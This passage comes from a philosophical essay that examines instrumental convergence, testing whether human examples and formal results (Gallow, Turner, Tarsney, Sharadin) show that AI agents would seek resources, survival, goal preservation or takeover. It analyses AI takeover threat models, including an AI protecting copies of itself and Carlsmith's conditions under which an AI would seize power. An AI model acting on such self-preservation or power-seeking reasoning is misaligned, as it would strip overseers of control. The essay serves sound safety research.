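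Turner doesn't think "because of evolution" explains how people come to have their values. Evolution shaped how people learn, and each person's learning then produces their values over a lifetime. We can know why natural selection favoured empathy without knowing how a child comes to feel it, or whether a different kind of learner could. Turner also argues that lessons can carry over despite a different origin. Aeroplanes didn't evolve and can lift loads no bird could, but the same aerodynamics keeps both in the air.

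This is a good reply to Pinker's claim that machines, being designed by engineers, lack our drives. Whether a drive could arise in a machine depends on how its training works, and the history of our own drives doesn't settle that. But Turner supports the money example less than he might seem to. He wants to find the mechanism behind human behavior, and explicitly doesn't want to extrapolate from how people behave to how machines will. People's desire for money is compatible with several mechanisms. If they want it because they have worked out what it will buy, any machine that plans could come to want it for the same reason. If years of reward have attached the desire to money itself, as with volunteers who go on earning chocolates they can't eat, we should expect the same only of machines that learn as we do. Turner expects the first general AI systems to form values more the way people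 do within a lifetime than the way theoretical ideal reasoners would.

Human evidence can also show that something is possible, and as Yudkowsky notes, one example is enough for that. Some people give up meat for the sake of animals that have no power over them, so a general intelligence can care about much weaker beings. Turner's critics answer that people treat one another decently partly because they are roughly equal in power, and that they treat most animals badly. That is a fair point about how common such concern is, but it doesn't show that such concern is impossible.

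How much carries over depends on how people build the agent. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. Language models also acquire some human patterns from training on human writing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes seriously the worry that current training produces a tangle of strange drives instead. He thinks strange motives can be safe, as long as they lead a system to reject opportunities to go rogue. But he accepts that they would make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, which is what the human examples are supposed to help with.

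### Which examples survive the differences

Of these examples, survival changes most between people and artificial agents. A person has one body, but a developer can run the same program on many machines. Hinton remarked in 2023 that such a system doesn't die when its hardware does, because the same instructions can run elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has a 90% chance of completing a task. Switching it off lowers that chance by 90 percentage points. If an identical program is working on the task independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%, and switching one off lowers it by only 9 points. With three programs, switching one off lowers it by less than 1 point. So software has much less reason than we do to protect any one copy.

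But copies help mainly against accidents. A company that decides to retire a program will usually retire all its copies, which puts the task at risk again. The program has reason to protect the continued pursuit of its goal, by itself or by anything else that shares it. The founder of a charity who picks a successor and writes strict rules for the trustees is therefore a better comparison than a person running from a burning house, because she is protecting a cause that she expects to outlive her.

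Money is useful only to machines that operate in a human economy, where an AI agent with a bank account could pay for computing time or hire people. For other machines, the equivalent is energy and materials. The example of health carries over less well, because most of what makes health valuable to us, such as freedom from pain, has no obvious counterpart in a machine. A machine does have to stay in working order, but technicians take care of that for a program in a data centre. Fuel stops and airports carry over easily because the need for them comes from the journey, so a driverless car would have to refuel too.

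The argument for seeking information may apply better to machines than to people. Good's theorem doesn't depend on bodies or markets, and people most often depart from it because they dread what they might learn. A machine that felt no such dread wouldn't have this reason to refuse a forecast. Information may also be easier for machines to acquire. Hinton pointed out that when one copy of a model learns something, the others can have it too, whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics is slow and painful. Bostrom's exceptions for useless knowledge and for the resources needed to store knowledge would still apply.

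Most of these differences suggest that human behaviour overstates what machines would want, since bodies, fear of death and evolved ambition all add to what people want. But Hobbes and Rawls both assumed that people are roughly equal in power, and this equality often makes us settle for less. A machine with no equals wouldn't have that reason to hold back, so evidence of human moderation is as hard to apply to machines as evidence of human greed.

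## What is left of the argument when the human examples are removed?

People are a poor sample of possible agents, so the case for instrumental convergence had better not depend on them. We can restate it for agents in general:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. Of the actions open to it, the agent takes the one it expects to do most for that goal.
3. For most goals, the action that does most also secures certain means, such as resources or the agent's own survival.
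4. Therefore most such agents will secure those means.

This argument doesn't mention people, so it is unaffected when the human examples are removed. It also covers which goals agents pursue, because the second premise is about what agents do. The conclusion follows if the goals agents actually have are a fair sample of the goals counted in the third premise. The remaining question is whether the premises are true.

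### Does the agent have a goal?

Omohundro supported the first two premises with the expected utility theorem. A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs the reasoning from this theorem to the conclusion that advanced AI will tend to be "goal-directed", meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. The post defends a link of this kind against the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who denies it.

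Almost anything can be described as maximising something. For example, a machine that runs in an empty loop forever behaves as if it gave a score of 1 to every future in which it loops and 0 to all the others. The forum post *Against Instrumental Convergence* bases its main objection on this. Every agent may maximise some function, but such functions are "merely encodings of the agent's decision algorithm". They are as complicated as the agent itself, and nothing simple follows from their existence.

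The post claims that most possible minds have no goals in the ordinary sense. If we searched at random for programs able to run a paperclip factory, we would mostly find programs that ran it just well enough to pass our test. With nothing left to do, such a program might shut itself down or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction.

Several readers of the post disagreed. One pointed out that "a random program" has no meaning until we specify how likely each program is to be picked, and that a suitable choice of probabilities can make any claim about random programs true. Another said that nobody picks AI systems at random, since people want them to achieve things. A third suggested that a program does not need a goal in the full sense. If it models possible futures and works backwards from the ones it ranks highly to the steps that lead there, it may find that power would make far more futures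 achievable.

The post's author answered with a chess program that, like Boudry's, considers only moves on the board. The author also discussed AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. If a random change during training had made it try to acquire more computing power, the change wouldn't have helped it win those games, and training would probably have discarded it. These are fair points about programs that plan inside a game, but they don't refute the first premise for systems that plan actions in the wider world.

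The second premise assumes that the agent knows a good deal about itself. According to Arbital, a program can't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more with more computing power. But a system could also come to seek computing power without understanding this. If its results improve whenever it has more, training may reinforce whatever behaviour got it the extra power.

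An agent that satisfies both premises may still have no use for the items on Bostrom's list. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. The argument therefore applies only to goals that gathering resources would advance, even after accounting for the time and trouble it takes. The third premise is that most goals are like this.

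### Two doors

The word "most" requires a way of counting goals. Arbital treats each goal as a short computer program that gives every outcome a score, takes all such programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, and excludes those that would take too long to run or to plan with. A type of strategy is convergent if the best plan anyone could find would be of that type for at least 90% of the remaining goals. Arbital admits that the threshold is arbitrary. Nobody can do this count, so the definition requires only that it "sure looks like" 90% of the goals would qualify.

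A much smaller case shows how such a count works. Door A leads to a room with a red token, and door B leads to a room with a green, a blue and a yellow token. Each agent goes through one door and takes one token, which ends the game. Each of the four colours is the favourite of a quarter of the agents. The agents who prefer red choose door A and everyone else chooses door B, so 75% of agents choose B.

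None of these agents cares about doors, and they have no bodies, money or ancestors that could explain why most of them choose door B. They choose it because more of the things an agent might want are behind it. This is a small but complete example of convergence on a means.

Suppose the agents care only about whether a token is red, so that green, blue and yellow count as one outcome, "not red". If the two outcomes are equally common as favourites, 50% of agents choose door B, although the rooms haven't changed. Suppose instead that the red token comes in nine sizes, all behind door A, and that agents may care about size. There are then twelve possible favourites, nine of them behind door A, so if all twelve are equally common, 75% of agents choose A.

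The result depends on which differences between outcomes we count, and the doors don't determine which ones to count. This is an old problem in probability theory. When we know nothing, we can treat every possibility as equally likely, but only after deciding how to divide up the possibilities.

When we count the outcomes that money makes possible, we hardly notice that the count depends on which differences matter, because we already know which ones matter to people. Nobody treats two banknotes with different serial numbers as different outcomes. We count the house, the boat and the trip to Japan, and rightly conclude that money leads to many of the things people want. For an unknown machine, we would need to know which outcomes to count as different. If the answer seems obvious, we are probably assuming that the machine cares about the same differences people do.

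The 75% also depends on the agent getting to choose again after it goes through door B. Suppose instead that it receives one of the three tokens at random. An agent that scores red at 6, green at 9, blue at 2 and yellow at 4 likes green best, but door B is worth only (9 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 5 to it on average, so it chooses door A, which is worth 6. If every agent's scores come independently from the same bell curve, half of the agents will choose A and half B, however many tokens are in the second room.

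### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves a general version of that last result, which holds for every one-off choice between two options. The paper is the most careful attempt to work out how much of Bostrom's list still holds when we assume nothing about what an agent wants. Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent will have desires, and that unless its designers take care, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks whether we can still predict anything about its choices.

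Gallow sets a low bar for convergence. An option counts as convergent if an agent with n options has more than a 1/n chance of taking it, even if the agent probably won't. Much like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. This is a human example, but he uses it only to show that the usefulness of a thing doesn't make it rational to pursue, and one case is enough to show that.

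In his model there is a finite list of "worlds", which are complete ways that things might turn out. The agent's desires give each world a score, and it takes the act with the highest expected utility, weighting each score by how likely that world is if it does the act. We don't know the scores, but Gallow makes three assumptions about them:

- We expect the same score, on average, for every world.
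- A score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

He also argues that in real decisions we should let the agent care about how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi may not want to stop calculating to dismantle humanity, even if doing so would get it more digits in the end. Under this rule, going through door A and going through door B never lead to exactly the same world.

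Gallow's agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the scores. Each score is equally likely to fall above or below the average, and the scores are independent, so the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the agent chooses only whether to acquire vast resources, and no further choice follows, it is 50% likely to acquire them.

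When there are more options or later choices, Gallow finds three biases, and two of them appear even though the agent uses nothing on Bostrom's list.

Suppose that the scores also follow a bell curve, with the same spread for every world. An option with a predictable result is then more likely to be best than one that could lead almost anywhere, because averaging over many worlds pulls an option's expected utility towards the middle. For example, suppose one option has a single certain result and two others could each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The expected utility of an uncertain option varies half as widely across agents as that of the certain one, since √(4 × ¼²) = ½. The certain option is best for about 40% of agents, and each of the others for about 30%. For the same reason, the certain option is also the worst for about 40% of agents.

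Gallow doesn't think this helps Bostrom. If anything, an agent that improves its own mind leaves more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. A bias towards something also doesn't necessarily make it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

In one of his cases, the agent is biased towards keeping its options open. It sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and the agent's scores for them come from the same bell curve, the first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it is 80% likely to wait on the first day. This is the two-door case again, with waiting as door B. The bias towards waiting holds whether the agent settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it or works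 out what its later self will want to do.

An agent that likes to have choices will not necessarily protect its life, even though death would end its choices. Gallow's example is a repeated game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Many more possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent that picks a plan based on random desires is much more likely to play the first round than to stop.

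**Preserving one's own desires** is the one goal on Bostrom's list that Gallow's argument still supports. Suppose an agent will soon choose between prizes a and b, and can first switch to new desires that would make it choose a. If it cares only about the prize, switching makes no difference if it prefers a, and makes it lose the prize it wanted if it prefers b. If it may also care about whether its desires change, keeping them lets it choose the better of two futures, while switching leaves it with only one. When the values it places on these three futures come from the same bell curve, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

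Even this item is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way. That seems right about an agent whose goals have already changed. But Gallow's agent decides beforehand, while it still has its old desires and can foresee which prize it would lose if they changed.

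Gallow's argument does not establish survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources as convergent instrumental goals. For each, he says, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue it than not. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but doesn't show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

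How damaging this is depends mostly on the assumption that an agent's scores for different worlds are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to love a world with 1,001. Its desires need not follow any pattern, so more material isn't useful to such agents in general. Arbital instead considers goals that a program of a few hundred bits can specify. Such a program can't store a separate score for each of billions of worlds, so it has to follow a rule, such as "the more paperclips, the better". For a goal like that, Arbital points out, every plan that makes paperclips can be improved with one more joule of energy. Resources are therefore useful for most goals under one method of counting but not under the other, and the method has to be chosen before any goals are counted.

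Gallow could defend his choice by arguing that orthogonality gives us no reason to favour tidy goals. He warns against judging the thesis by the handful of desires that spring to mind, since that would project humanlike desires onto an alien intelligence. Arbital's defenders could reply that a rule can be simple without being human. I don't think either side can settle this by argument alone, because neither method describes how machines get their goals. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire. He sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms, and ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want.

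### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) is one of several works that try to prove a general version of the two-door result. The aim is to show that for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, the best policy steers towards places from which the agent can still reach many others. That would establish convergence from the layout of the environment, with no evidence about people. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes such theorems as attempts to formalise the idea that artificial agents are likely to be power-seeking, and disputes how much they show about danger. Gallow points out that Turner and colleagues define power as having more options, and that work of this kind usually lets different actions lead to the same outcome, so the agent can't care how it got there. Turner thought these formalisms "great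 abstractions" for understanding the subject, and said he wouldn't dream of introducing anyone to it through the informal debate between LeCun and Russell.

### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Even when we know what an agent wants, it may be unclear whether acquiring more resources would promote the agent's goals. Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are. He says this sounds obvious, but that a conclusion that might lead us to stop building such machines needs better support than that. He therefore tests the claim against the two main philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal.

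On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline, but choosing that baseline is difficult. Sharadin tests the possible baselines with the example of Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton.

Comparing an action with doing nothing doesn't always show whether the action promotes a goal. Suppose Artie will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing is then the way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

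We might instead compare the action with not performing it. Suppose an email to either the chair of the department or the dean will get Artie the job, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees that he gets the job, but on this account it doesn't promote that goal, because he would have succeeded anyway.

Or we might compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Artie gets the job and now wants tenure:

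| Artie's plan | How likely he is to adopt it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before he decides how much to publish, his chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. If he publishes sporadically, it drops to 75%, so on this account sporadic publishing works against his goal. That is absurd, because he might otherwise never have published.

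Sharadin's solution, developed with the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. On this view, reasons for action are comparative too.

He illustrates how this affects alarming conclusions with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This sounds terrifying if the comparison with poison is left out, but the full claim gives us cause for concern only if Brett is likely to face a choice between those two options.

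Bostrom's claim depends on what we compare extreme resources with. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has no other options. Sharadin remarks that we could prevent that situation by guaranteeing every agent a moderate amount, as a kind of basic income. Having reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but he denies that doing so promotes most goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars will serve him no better than one dollar. A goal such as belonging to the middle class would even rule out extreme wealth.

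The other account concerns "fit", or how closely the world matches the goal. An agent that wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach promotes its goal each time it counts another grain, because the world becomes a little more like the one it wants. This account can handle goals that nobody could achieve, where no action raises the probability of success. But it helps Bostrom even less, because resources improve the fit only if they are part of what the agent wanted. If the agent gains a vast stock of energy but counts no more sand, the world is no closer to the one it wants. The obvious reply is that resources make the full count more likely, but that reply relies on the probabilistic account and its comparisons.

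Sharadin's cases are mostly about people, but he could make his argument without them. The example of the agent that has to deliver a quart of milk would work as well as the one about the man who wants gum.

The most serious challenge comes from goals that have no natural end, such as calculating digits of pi, the kind Bostrom mostly discusses. Sharadin makes two replies. First, Bostrom's conclusion was about superintelligent agents in general, so he would have to show that most of their goals have no natural end, and he hasn't. Second, it may be better to have extreme resources than moderate ones, but not better to pursue them, because the attempt is harder and can fail in more ways, some of them disastrous. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life pursuing them.

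Sharadin's account of promotion is persuasive, but the argument as I gave it above already includes the comparison he asks for, because under its second premise the agent takes the best of all the actions open to it. Arbital's example of the $20,000 plane ticket illustrated the same point. His objection then applies to the third premise, where it amounts to the claim that for a great many goals the best action is a moderate one.

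Arbital has an answer to Sharadin on open-ended goals. It supposes that a superintelligence with no initial opposition could spread as far as possible, absorb all the matter it reached and make 10⁵⁵ paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips will prefer a more modest plan only if it expects that plan to yield even more. Sharadin's warning that the pursuit might end in disaster carries a lot of weight if people or other machines could stop the agent, but little otherwise. So a good part of the disagreement is about whether the agent has rivals, and we can't learn that from any account of promotion.

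### Is the idea clear enough to be wrong?

Arepo (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction, and suspects that no definition could fix this. Arepo groups the idea with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, and says that such predictions have rarely come true. Even on the best interpretation Arepo can find, it is a much worse guide to AI behaviour than a good general model should be. Arepo still thinks that forecasts of an AI takeover rely heavily on it as an unstated assumption, and wants something better grounded to replace it. Arepo describes the essay as a work in progress by a non-expert.

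The charge of looseness is fair for much of the popular literature, which uses "subgoal" for both getting to an airport and taking control of the world. The example of the two doors also supports the charge, because if someone claims that most agents will choose door B, we can't tell whether they are right unless they say which outcomes they are counting.

But calling the thesis "incoherent" goes too far. Gallow, whom Arepo quotes at the top of the essay, stated the thesis precisely and then showed that most of it was false in that form, which he couldn't have done if it were incoherent. Arbital's definition also makes clear what would count for and against the thesis, even if nobody can tally it. The thesis is really a family of precise claims under one name, some true and some false.

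Arbital, which defends the idea of instrumental convergence, says that it is not a forecast. The claim describes the whole range of possible agents, and people might deliberately build one that doesn't want more resources, for example by giving it a limited task and a penalty for side effects. The claim does imply that this would take effort, and that if the effort failed the machine would go back to wanting more. To make a prediction, we also need to know what people will build and how well they will do it.

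### Where a person slips back in

Part of the argument survives without human examples. If an agent makes plans about the world, will have further choices to make, and could want any of the things on an agreed list, it will usually prefer an action that keeps more of the list within reach. If more material always serves its goal better, and nobody can stop it, it has reason to gather a great deal of material. If these two claims are true, they are true of machines too, and Good's theorem about free information gives a third claim of the same kind.

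All three are conditional, and we can assume that a person meets most of the conditions. Anyone we imagine has years ahead of them, many more choices to make, and dozens of aims, so it makes sense for them to keep their options open and save some money. A reader who goes from "I would want resources whatever I was trying to do" to "so would it" tacitly assumes that the agent has those years and aims too. But the agent with the milk has only one errand and no use for savings.

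Some of the argument's conditions fail for people. We have goals we can finish, other people get in our way, and getting rich is often not worth the effort. Thinking of a person should therefore make a reader doubt that an agent would take everything it could. It rarely does, perhaps because the example has by this point changed from a person to the paperclip maker. The reader combines the wide range of aims found in human life with the machine's limitless appetite, but no single agent in the argument has been shown to have both.

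## Do the examples support wanting some power, or all of it?

Most people who want money want only a useful amount, enough to pay the rent and stop working one day, while the paperclip maker wants everything it can reach. Thorstad argues that even if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it, and an agent that does pursue it won't necessarily do so to a catastrophic degree.

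### The bank Thorstad wouldn't rob

Goal realization is about individual goals, but goal pursuit is about agents, who usually have several. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he occasionally bends these scruples, but says he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

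The words "get away with it" remove the fear of prison, so only the scruples can explain why he refuses. There is some evidence that people aren't just flattering themselves when they claim such scruples. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments on whether people misreport private information when lying would pay. In a typical experiment, a volunteer rolls a die that nobody else can see and earns more for reporting a higher number. The volunteers lied surprisingly little, though economists had assumed for decades that people would lie in such cases. The sums are usually small, and someone who won't cheat for a few dollars might do it for a few million. Still, the result supports Thorstad's picture of people who turn down money because taking it would be wrong.

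The bank example counts more against the second step than the first. Thorstad does pursue money, and says he very much hopes to be paid every month, but he refuses only one way of getting it. A counterexample to goal pursuit itself would be someone who could use more money but doesn't seek it, such as a retired teacher who would rather garden than earn extra by tutoring. Many people are like that, but nearly everyone in a market society has sought some money at some time, so goal pursuit is roughly true of people if the amounts are modest.

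Thorstad observes that few of us would rob a bank and that hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most of us find world domination rather unappealing, and not only because we expect to fail. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to show both that power would be useful to machines and that machines would care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to achieve their goals.

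### Where an agent stops

We can state the disagreement in terms of costs and benefits. Let B(r) be the benefit to an agent's goals of having r units of resources, and C(r) the full cost of getting them, including effort, danger and any wrongdoing that the agent minds. The agent keeps acquiring as long as the next unit adds more benefit than cost, so it stops where

B′(r) = C′(r)

Goal realization is the claim that B rises with r for a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that the stopping point is usually higher than what the agent has now. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that the stopping point is so high that people would lose control of their future.

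Suppose the benefit grows with the logarithm of r, as reported well-being does with income, and the next unit is worth about 100/r. If each unit costs 1, the agent stops at 100 units. If better technology lowers the cost to 0.01, it stops at 10,000. If the cost falls to zero, it never stops, even though its desires have not changed.

Bostrom's main reply to people who find human moderation reassuring is that mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything an agent wanted, and would make getting more of them far easier. A probe that mined what it found and built copies of itself could settle much of the observable universe after one successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to build stronger defences and computers that worked out better ways of running the planet. Bostrom thinks an agent might keep expanding indefinitely,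 even if each addition brought a smaller gain than the last. Impatience wouldn't stop it either, because an agent that cares little about what it will own in 100 million years also cares little about the resources a launch would use at that point.

Bostrom's argument explains why human moderation is weaker evidence than it looks. The retired teacher turns down tutoring because it would take time away from her garden, and she might well accept the money if it simply arrived. But such tradeoffs can't fully explain people's moderation, since most of those Bain and Bongiorno surveyed passed up an imaginary $100 billion that was free.

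His argument also applies only to some kinds of cost. Technology can make energy easier to obtain, but it doesn't make robbery less wrong. If taking the next unit harms someone and the agent cares about that harm, C′ stays above zero however good the probes are.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Even a goal that seems small can give an agent a use for ever more resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be quite certain that there are exactly 32 and that all of them meet the specifications, so it can keep using more resources to check.

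Suppose that success is worth 1 to the agent, that there is one chance in a thousand that it has made a mistake, and that each round of checking and repair cuts the remaining chance of a mistake to a tenth. The first round is then worth 0.0009, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. The gains never reach zero, so if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it always has a reason to check once more. If each round lowers the agent's utility by 0.00001, it checks twice and stops. Bostrom states these conditions, saying that the agent continues only if there is no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility.

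The example shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. But although this agent always wants to check again, it wants to only very weakly. The sixth round of checking is worth less than one hundred-millionth as much to it as the paperclips, so even a very slight reluctance to harm people would outweigh it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is much harder to restrain, because the billionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first.

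The agent also has to care about tiny improvements. One that was satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success would have no reason to check at all. Yudkowsky answers this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He argues that for a very lazy person who could build tireless genies to serve him, doing so might be the laziest option, and that a lazy AI might likewise build a successor that wasn't lazy. This is a real worry, because a standard of "good enough" permits many plans, including terrible ones, but it also permits counting the paperclips once and stopping. To predict that the agent would build such a successor, we need a reason why it would choose that over the easier plan.

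### One want without a limit

Even if most of an agent's goals are small, perhaps one that can't be satisfied is enough to make it keep wanting more power. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about people in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their online supplement. You want enough oxygen and no more, but your desire for wealth or acclaim is probably harder to satisfy, and they hope you would go on improving the world for as long as you saw easy ways to do it.

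If more power always helps with one of an agent's goals, even after it stops helping with the others, the agent always gains from more power. By this standard, many ordinary people would always gain from more power. But someone who wants without limit to improve the world has a strong reason not to seize the world from the people who live there. An unlimited goal in a machine is alarming only if its other goals don't give it enough reason to avoid pursuing that goal harmfully.

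It also matters how quickly additional resources lose value. *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a paperclip-making AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If every additional unit of resources is worth the same to the AI, it values the attempt as much as a guaranteed half of the universe, so people would have to offer it more than half to keep it from rebelling.

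Suppose instead that a share x of the universe is worth x/(x + 0.001) to the AI. It still always prefers a larger share, but the first thousandth is worth about as much to it as all the rest. A 50% chance of everything is worth about 0.4995 to this AI, the same as a guaranteed share of just under a thousandth. To give up that chance, the previous AI would demand more than half the universe and this one about 0.1% of it, although both always want more. Most people seem closer to the second AI, since few would risk a comfortable life on a coin toss to own everything.

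### Scruples about the route and scruples about the result

Carlsmith has a human example of his own, about an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting about $10 million, after which she would have to flee abroad and live under another name. He separates four things that affect her choice: how satisfied she is with her present life, how much she wants the money ("ambition"), how much she minds lying and stealing to get it ("inhibition"), and how much she fears being caught ("failure aversion"). If p is her chance of success, we can write this roughly as a rule that she steals only if

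p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction

Say her ambition is 100, her failure aversion 120, her inhibition 80 and her satisfaction 40. With an even chance of success, stealing scores 50 − 60 − 80 = −90, so she stays at her desk. If she were certain to succeed, it would score 100 − 80 = 20, which is still less than her satisfaction of 40. Thorstad is in this position at the bank, held back by scruples alone. But if she also found a route to the money that involved no lying or stealing as she understands them, her inhibition would drop to zero, the score would rise to 100, and she would take the money.

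Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI takeover implicitly assume a machine that could take over very easily and in many different ways, so that it needn't worry about failure and can avoid methods it objects to. Such a machine would try to take over even if it valued the result only slightly more than its best alternative. Without that assumption, the usefulness of power isn't enough to show that an AI would attempt a takeover, and Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work was too vague about this. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if progress were very fast, but far from obvious, since slightly weaker AI systems would already be working on security and competing with it.

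Carlsmith's point about finding another route applies only to scruples about means. An employee who won't hack a computer might still keep money that the payroll office sent her by mistake, but someone who objects to ruling over everyone would object to every route that leads there. Thorstad's remark that world domination is unappealing is an objection to the result. It would restrain even an agent that was certain to succeed, so the argument for catastrophe depends on the assumption that the machine doesn't share it.

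One argument for that assumption is that most possible sets of values don't include it. Thorstad replies with another story about himself, in which he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, we get a Thorstad who robs her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts put a crime at the top. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing could not easily have produced those other values, and listing more crimes doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

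This is a good objection to treating a count of possible values as a forecast. But Thorstad's decency has causes, such as a childhood among people who cared how he behaved, and we don't know whether training gives machines anything equivalent. He argues that even imperfect moral learning should be enough for a superintelligence to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model understands morality, but it doesn't show that the model would act on that understanding, since a swindler can also explain why fraud is wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation and says that anyone who expects superintelligent machines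 to lack the motivation must argue for it. But anyone who relies on their having it needs an argument too.

### Easy to please and hard to please

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) shows in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we often can't say which of two positions gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. So far we have written as though everyone agreed on what counts as more power.

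Tarsney says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. All he assumes about its goals is that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. If the first lets the agent improve on the second in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. These results give the thesis some support, but real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

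His proof that such choices can't always be ranked uses a case that we can work through with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent rules out one outcome of its choice and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it picks a favourite, which then has a 1/2 chance, and each of the others has a 1/6 chance. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

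| | Strike out one outcome | Back one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. People differ in the same way. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ruin buys insurance, and someone who will be happy only with an Olympic medal wants a better chance of winning one. Neither position simply offers more power, so we can't predict which one an unknown agent will choose from the claim that agents seek power.

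Tarsney expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of machines that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In the model, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as any other position for every agent, and he argues that coming close to it is nearly as attractive. He thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world with many competing powers, like ours, because seeking power there is risky and can deprive a person of a quiet private life.

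Tarsney adds that absolute power won't tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good. In the table's second position, the hard-to-please agent would accept almost a 50% risk of getting nothing it wants for the chance of absolute power. In the first position, the easy-to-please agent already has everything it wants and would accept no risk at all. A machine that only ever wants more paperclips is about as hard to please as an agent can be, while a person with a decent job and a garden is fairly easy to please. We therefore can't infer much about Bostrom's machine from contented people, or about agents in general from that machine.

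Even absolute power in Tarsney's sense need not take anything from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that each would accept whatever another suggested. Each could have any pizza they chose, and nobody would lose anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, as would presumably be true of us and a machine that wanted Earth for raw material.

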